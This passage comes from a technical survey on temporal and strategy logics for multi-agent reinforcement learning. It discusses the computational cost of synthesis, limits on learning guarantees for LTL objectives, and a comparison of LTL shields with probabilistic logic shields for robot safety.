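To learn such strategies, Hahn and colleagues turn the formula into a game in which group C chooses its actions first and the other agents respond. One side maximises the probability that the formula holds, and the other minimises it. The method can also require a minimum probability, but if the true probability exactly equals this threshold, the estimates keep fluctuating around it and learning cannot determine whether the requirement is met.

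ATL can also be useful before training. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simplified model of the environment and a team task written in a cooperative fragment of ATL. A model checker finds a strategy for the team, and a program converts the strategy into a reward machine, which it then splits into one machine per agent. In tests that included the coloured buttons task, agents learned at least as efficiently with these machines as with earlier ones.

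Adalat and colleagues object that ATL treats all agents outside the group as opponents, which is often too pessimistic when those agents have their own goals. They instead require the joint policy to be an approximate Nash equilibrium. This condition is separate from the temporal formulas, and an agent can appear to meet its formula's threshold even if the joint policy is unstable. This probably happened in the apple-harvesting game. When each agent in turn trained further while the others kept their policies, the agents' individual gains in success probability added up to about 0.21. The target was a gain of at most 0.05 for each agent.

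### Strategies as variables

Strategy logic can express more than ATL because it names strategies and lets a formula state which agent uses which strategy. The order of "for every" and "there exists" then matters. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a ship that has to pass a pirate by one of two routes when neither can see the other.

- ∃y ∀x (ship, y)(pirate, x) ψ means that one strategy for the ship works against every pirate. This is false because the pirate can wait on whichever route the ship takes.
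- ∀x ∃y (pirate, x)(ship, y) ψ means that the ship has a suitable answer to each pirate strategy. This is true, but the ship has to know the pirate's strategy to choose the answer.

In SLICR, a neural network estimates the opponent's strategy from the agent's own observations. The agent trains against a collection of opponents, and its reward measures how well the run satisfies the temporal part of the formula.

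The table compares agents trained with the two orders of quantifiers. It shows median goals in a football task and median win rates in a battle from the video game StarCraft II.

| Task | Responds to opponent, familiar | One strategy for all, familiar | Responds to opponent, new | One strategy for all, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, run to score | 47 | 12 | 37 | 14 |
| Battle, three against three | 100% | 98% | 86% | 87% |

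Inferring the opponent's strategy helped greatly in football but made almost no difference in this battle. Part of the gain in football may come from network size, because the responding agents had about 630,000 parameters and the others had about 334,000.

"For every strategy" is also much weaker in training than in the logic. The agents meet only a limited collection of opponents, and the objective is the average result against them. The program even tries to exclude experience against opponents that act at random. A high score is therefore evidence of how the agents perform against similar opponents, but does not show that the formula is true.

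Strategy logic can also express that a Nash equilibrium exists, which requires comparing outcomes before and after an agent switches strategy. The grammar that Rafieioskouei and colleagues use would need to be extended to express this comparison, because it gives each agent only one strategy at a time and then evaluates a single temporal formula.

### Comparing one run with another

Some requirements concern the relation between different runs. At the bridge, the designer might want neither robot to have a built-in advantage, so that for every possible run there is another in which the robots' turns are reversed. HyperLTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, can express this:

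∀τ ∃τ′ G ((first1 in τ ↔ first2 in τ′) ∧ (first2 in τ ↔ first1 in τ′))

No LTL formula can express this requirement. Suppose a system has two possible runs, one where robot 1 always goes first and one where robot 2 does. The system meets the requirement, but no longer does if we remove one of the runs. An LTL formula that holds for both runs also holds for the one that remains, so it cannot distinguish the original system from the reduced one. The HyperLTL formula still does not ensure equal shares, because it does not constrain how likely each run is.

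*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents to satisfy HyperLTL formulas. In its main example, a firefighter must put out three fires while a medic rescues two victims. The two must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has reached it. The formula has the form "for every path of the firefighter, there is a path of the medic", so the medic must adapt to the firefighter.

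If a trace records both agents' positions, as it does in a Markov game, an ordinary LTL formula can state all the requirements in this example, including "the medic stays out of this cell until the firefighter has reached it", without comparing separate runs. HyperLTL adds only the information about who adapts to whom. Hsu and colleagues argue instead that LTL is too restrictive for such tasks because it implicitly applies the same requirement to all paths.

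ATL* allows any LTL formula after ATL's group operator, but it cannot compare the results of several strategic interactions or require several agents to follow the same strategy, as Beutner and Finkbeiner point out in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*. A designer therefore cannot use ATL* to require that both robots at the bridge run identical software, even though, as with the two doors, identical policies can make collisions hard to avoid.

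## What each approach costs to compute, learn and model

Turning a written specification into something agents can use takes computing time, training experience and knowledge of the environment. Temporal formulas and logic programs differ in how much of each they require.

### Synthesis from temporal formulas

Computing a shield from a temporal formula is a form of reactive synthesis, which means building a program that satisfies a formula whatever its environment does. Pnueli and Rosner showed in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) that this task is complete for doubly exponential time if the specification can be any LTL formula. No algorithm can avoid growth like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ in the worst case, where n is the length of the formula, and this number exceeds four billion at n = 5.

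The problem is even harder for a team without a central controller. In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (1990), Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can always decide whether several programs that each see only part of the input can jointly satisfy an LTL formula. Any general method for finding local shields must therefore sometimes fail or run forever, as we saw with Melcer and colleagues' SAT-based method.

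Synthesis is much faster for some restricted kinds of formula. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar, 2006) studies specifications of the form "if the environment keeps doing certain things forever, the system must keep doing certain other things forever", together with safety rules. Synthesis for these specifications takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. The request formula fits this form because it only requires its two-state automaton to keep returning to "clear". Pure safety games are faster still to solve, taking time proportional to their size.

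But these results measure time in terms of the number of states, and that number itself grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Four robots on 36 cells

Suppose robots move on a 6 × 6 grid, and each can go in four directions or stay. A central shield has to classify every joint action in every joint state:

| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | Pairs to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
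| 1 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 25 | 32,400 |
| 3 | 46,656 | 125 | 5,832,000 |
| 4 | 1,679,616 | 625 | 1,049,760,000 |

Each additional robot multiplies the number of pairs by 180, so four robots have about a billion before the automaton for the formula is added. If the formula gives each robot the one-step deadline from the background section, the automaton has to record which of the four are waiting. There are 16 combinations, which raises the total to about 17 billion. A longer deadline requires more states, because the automaton has to count how many steps each robot has waited. With a deadline of five steps, each robot needs six states instead of two, and the total rises to about 1.4 trillion.

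These numbers help explain why ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesise central shields for more than two robots on their maps. The formula was not the main obstacle, because "never collide" needs only a two-state automaton.

A coarser abstraction reduces the number of states, but less so for larger teams. If the shield records only the robots' positions relative to each other, two robots have 121 joint states instead of 1,296, a reduction by a factor of almost 11. With four robots, the number falls by a factor of less than four, to 450,241. Some synthesis tools store large sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing them, which can help a great deal if the states have enough regular structure.

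The designer could instead build a shield for each pair of robots. Four robots would need six shields, which would have to classify only 194,400 state-action pairs in total. But the shields' corrections could conflict, because a robot that moves out of one robot's way may move into another's.

### Queries to a logic program

A logic program has no synthesis step, but computing a probability from it can also be hard. Suppose a program has 20 facts, each independently true with probability 0.5. All 1,048,576 possible worlds are then equally likely, so a query with probability 0.25 is true in 262,144 of them. Finding the probability therefore means counting the solutions of a logical formula. This problem is #P-hard, and it is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has any solution.

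ProbLog does most of this work once, by compiling the program into a circuit. In the coin program from the background section, "someHeads" is true if the first coin shows heads, or if the first shows tails and the second shows heads. These two cases cannot both occur, so their probabilities can be added:

P(someHeads) = p₁ + (1 − p₁) · p₂.

With the original probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives 0.8. If they change to 0.9 and 0.2, the same circuit gives 0.92, with no need to list the worlds again. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* compares two standard kinds of circuit for this purpose.

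Yang and colleagues point out that the time for each query is linear in the size of the circuit, so shields are practical when the circuit is small. But the circuit can be exponentially large, and in Pac-Man it became too slow with a four-step lookahead.

*On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Cozman and Mauá, 2017) examines how hard it is to decide whether the probability of a query, given some evidence, exceeds a threshold, and how this depends on the kind of program. For programs without variables or circular rules, the problem is complete for PP, the class of yes-or-no problems that corresponds to #P, and is about as hard as the same problem for Bayesian networks.

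Variables make the problem harder because each rule stands for many cases. With ten robots, a predicate with two arguments, such as `waits_for(X, Y)`, stands for 100 statements, and one with six arguments stands for a million. Even with a bounded number of arguments and no negation, the problem is believed to be harder than PP. With no bound, it is complete for PEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of PP.

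Circular rules are not always a problem. The rule for blocked robots in the last section refers to itself, but Cozman and Mauá show that programs like this are no harder than programs without such circles. The trouble begins when a circle passes through "not". We can adapt one of their examples to the doorway:

```
0.7::works(r1).
enter(r1) :- works(r1), \+ enter(r2).
enter(r2) :- \+ enter(r1).
```

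If robot 1 is broken, robot 2 enters. If robot 1 works, which has probability 0.7, the rules allow either robot to enter but don't determine which. One interpretation gives only a range for the probability that robot 1 enters, from 0 to 0.7. Another leaves the outcome undefined whenever robot 1 works. Neither provides the single number that a shield needs, and ProbLog does not accept programs with such ambiguous outcomes. A designer who wants each robot's program to reason about the other's decision therefore has to remove the circular dependency, for example by letting one robot choose first.

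### Logic shields for larger teams

Chatterji and Acar note that their method scales linearly with the number of agents, because each agent has its own program, but that the programs become computationally demanding as the state and action spaces grow.

The growth is linear if each program stays the same size. But if a rule forbids a robot from choosing the same door as any other robot, each program needs facts about all the others. A team of four then has 12 sets of these facts, and a team of ten has 90. This quadratic growth is manageable because each program can check the other robots one at a time and multiply the results. If a rule instead treats every combination of the others' actions differently, and each robot has five actions, each program needs 125 cases in a team of four and almost two million in a team of ten.

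Probabilistic logic shields need less computation than a central shield mainly because they don't check the joint action. Temporal shields can save computation in the same way, as Brorholt and colleagues did by giving each car its own shield. The difference in computation between the published methods therefore depends mainly on whether the shield is central and how far it looks ahead, and little on which of the two languages it uses.

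### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

Agents that learn from a temporal formula without a model may also need an unlimited amount of experience. The usual standard for a learning guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and after a number of samples that can be calculated in advance, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on its unknown transition probabilities.

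Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that most LTL formulas do not allow such a guarantee. Their main example can be pictured as a robot in front of a door with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other locks it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. There are two possible environments, which differ only in which button opens the door, and the formula is "eventually the door opens".

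A robot that knows the right button can keep pressing it until the door opens, so it succeeds with probability 1. A robot that keeps pressing the wrong one always fails. But until the robot has seen the door open or lock, it can't tell the buttons apart and can only guess. The probability that N presses have no effect is (1 − p)ᴺ, so any algorithm needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this gives:

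| Probability p that a press has an effect | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

Whatever number the designer fixes in advance, p could be so small that it isn't enough.

This argument depends on unlimited time. If p is one in a million and there is no limit on presses, the right button is certain to open the door eventually, while the wrong one is certain to fail. If the door had to open within ten presses, even the right button would succeed with a probability of only about 0.00001, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

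The two buttons cause the same problem for the safety formula "the door never locks". Yang, Littman and Carbin show that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. Every other formula has a trace that can loop for any number of steps and still be continued in a way that reverses the outcome. They use this trace to build a pair of environments like the two with buttons.

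Adding a deadline to each request, as in the background section, does not make the formula learnable in this sense, because "always" still covers infinitely many requests. The designer also has to limit the length of the run.

Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested several existing algorithms on the two-button problem, with values of p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose sharply as p fell.

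### When a tiny error reverses the best policy

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* by asking how much harm a small error in the estimated probabilities can do. In a version of their example, a robot on a ledge must never fall. It can stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump to a platform, which always fails.

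Now suppose the robot's estimates are slightly wrong. They put the risk of falling at 0.1% for each step it stays, and the chance that a jump succeeds at 0.1%. Under these estimates, a robot that stays forever eventually falls with probability 1, so jumping looks better. The robot jumps and falls, although staying would have kept it safe forever. Errors of any size above zero have the same effect.

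Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because distant events count for little, so small errors in the probabilities cause only small losses. Alur and colleagues use this difference to prove that, however the safety formula is translated into discounted rewards, a policy that is nearly optimal for the rewards may not be nearly optimal for the formula. Almanac has a related difficulty because its discount threshold depends on the unknown game.

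### Ways around the result

The simplest solution is to specify only a limited number of steps. The sample bound of Jothimurugan and colleagues, for example, applies to runs with a fixed maximum length. The requirement "the robot stays safe for 100 steps" needs about 100 terms when written directly in LTL, but some specification languages express it more briefly.

A designer can also change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that agents can learn objectives, such as discounted reward, whose value can be calculated to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of the run. Yang, Littman and Carbin conjecture that discounted approximations of LTL are also learnable if the discount stays fixed. But if the discount is too low, the agent may reliably learn the wrong policy.

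Another option is to assume some knowledge of the environment, which can make a PAC guarantee possible. If the designer knows the smallest nonzero transition probability, the button problem has a fixed worst case. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead uses a known mixing time, which measures how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour.

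Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, give a much tighter bound for goals that must recur forever. An agent might, for instance, maximise its chance of servicing certain places again and again while keeping a minimum probability of always returning to its charging station. For each pair of a state and an action, the algorithm needs about

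1/p + B/ε²

samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities, and B is an upper bound on the expected time before the agent enters a set of states that it never leaves. The designer has to know both.

If B is 100 and ε is 0.05, the second term is 40,000. The first term is 1,000 when p = 0.001 and a million when p = 0.000001. In an earlier bound, the corresponding second term was about 160 billion for an environment with 100 states. Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than their bound.

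The 1/p term is needed even if the agent never leaves its starting area. Suppose a robot circles a building and passes a door that either opens once in a million rounds or never opens. The robot can visit the room behind the door infinitely often in the first case and never in the second, and only long observation can distinguish the two.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) needs no prior knowledge but gives a weaker guarantee. Its algorithm works in stages and sets its guess for the smallest transition probability to 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. It reduces the tolerance and the allowed failure probability in the same way.

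If the true minimum is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards. At some stage, the tolerance also becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so a nearly optimal policy has to be optimal. The failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm returns only optimal policies after some stage. However, nobody can tell from the data when it has reached that stage.

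Palasamudram and colleagues study goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states". They argue that this also covers LTL, because known methods can reduce any LTL objective to reaching a suitable set of states.

The negative results also apply to teams, since a single agent is a team of one. The positive results apply only if a central learner controls the whole team. For the four robots on 36 cells, that learner would need about 42 trillion samples, or 40,000 for each of the roughly one billion joint state-action pairs.

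Shielded agents partly avoid the problem. A hard shield doesn't have to learn safety from samples, because the designer has already listed what can happen. If the model includes the possibility that a button locks the door, the shield blocks that button from the first step, however small its probability p. Probabilistic logic shields usually evaluate only the next step, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to their safety estimates, but they don't guarantee safety over an infinite run.

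### How much the designer has to know

Both kinds of shield use knowledge in place of some experience, and researchers disagree about which kind needs more knowledge. Chatterji and Acar write that the LTL shields of ElSayed-Aly, Melcer and their colleagues require a lot of knowledge of the environment, while probabilistic logic shields need only the safety-related parts of the state. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument against shields that need a full Markov model.

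Shields need less modelling than this contrast implies. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require only a coarse abstraction that is sufficient to predict violations. For a search and rescue mission, for example, a designer could build one from low-resolution satellite images, and the robots would still have to learn the details of the terrain. The abstraction for the row of six cells contains nothing about rewards or targets. The shield of Jansen and colleagues does need a Markov model, but that model leaves out everything that doesn't affect safety.

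The abstraction has to describe what can happen after every joint action, so that the synthesis can follow the consequences for as long as necessary. For the two robots in the row of six cells, this already takes 99 entries, one for each combination of the 11 possible distances and nine joint actions. A logic program that looks one step ahead, by contrast, needs only the current situation and the immediate effect of each action.

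But this advantage depends on the short horizon. When Yang and colleagues extended their Pac-Man program to two steps, they had to describe how the ghosts move. A one-step program may also need a prediction of the other agents' next actions, as in the two-door example.

The designer of a logic program also has to specify how likely each danger is, whereas for a hard shield they only have to specify which events are possible. This can favour the hard shield in a team of learning agents. Another robot may become more or less likely to enter a doorway as it learns, so a probability estimated at the start of training can become badly wrong. An abstraction that allows the robot either to enter or to stay out remains correct throughout training.

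### When the model is wrong

Suppose a robot's base policy is to enter a doorway with probability 0.7 and otherwise wait, which is safe. Another robot enters half the time, and the two collide if both enter. The table shows what happens with three descriptions of the danger, of which only the last is correct.

| Risk of entering, according to the designer | Hard shield: robot enters | Hard shield: collision | Logic shield: robot enters | Logic shield: collision |
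|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 35% | 70% | 35% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 34% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 54% | 27% |

If the designer overlooks the danger, neither shield helps. The hard shield prevents collisions if its model includes the danger at all, even if the designer greatly underestimates how likely it is. The logic shield barely changes the policy when the risk estimate is too low. Even with the correct estimate, it leaves a 27% chance of a collision, although the safety penalty could reduce this during training.

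The hard shield does worse than the logic shield when the designer models a danger that doesn't exist. If the other robot never enters, a hard shield that assumes a collision is possible still makes the first robot wait forever. A logic shield with an estimated risk of 10% lets the first robot enter 68% of the time, almost as often as it would without a shield.

Wrong rules can also be harder to notice in a logic program. If an abstraction leaves no safe choice from the starting state, synthesis fails and the designer knows something is wrong. A ProbLog program with a missing rule still returns a safety value for every action, and actions without a rule count as safe. Synthesis can miss mistakes too, because an abstraction that omits a dangerous event usually makes a shield easier to find.

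An incorrect sensor reading with high confidence can cause errors in either shield. Probabilistic logic shields have the advantage when the sensor reports its uncertainty. A hard shield can avoid reducing an uncertain reading to a single value by accounting for every possible value, but this may leave the robot with very few actions.

Both methods also depend on human design work. Chatterji and Acar say that relying on expert-written rules limits how well their approach scales to complex environments. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided their maps into regions by hand and left automating this to future work.

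### The missing comparison

No experiment appears to compare LTL shields with probabilistic logic shields on the same multi-agent task. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues published their results two years before the paper on probabilistic logic shields, and compared their shields with unshielded learning. Chatterji and Acar also used only unshielded agents as a baseline.

The closest test of the two approaches is a single-agent comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which a rejection-based shield used the same sensors and rules as the logic shield. This is a useful comparison of filtering actions with reweighting them, but the filter was not synthesised from a temporal formula. Yang and colleagues left out shields that need a full model of the environment because they considered them inapplicable to their tasks.

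The published scores can't be compared directly, because a violation is a collision in the grid maps of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues but a failure to cooperate in most of Chatterji and Acar's games. The two papers also use different learning algorithms and rewards. Neither tests its multi-agent shields with noisy sensors.

The two-robot grid maps would be a good place to start a comparison, because central LTL shields already work there. Both kinds of shield could receive the same information about the robots' positions and use the same learning algorithm. With a correct abstraction, the LTL shield should prevent every collision, so it would be more informative to measure the rewards, the computing time, and the number of collisions when the sensors or the model contain errors. The test should also include local LTL shields, because otherwise an advantage of central control could be mistaken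 for an advantage of temporal logic.
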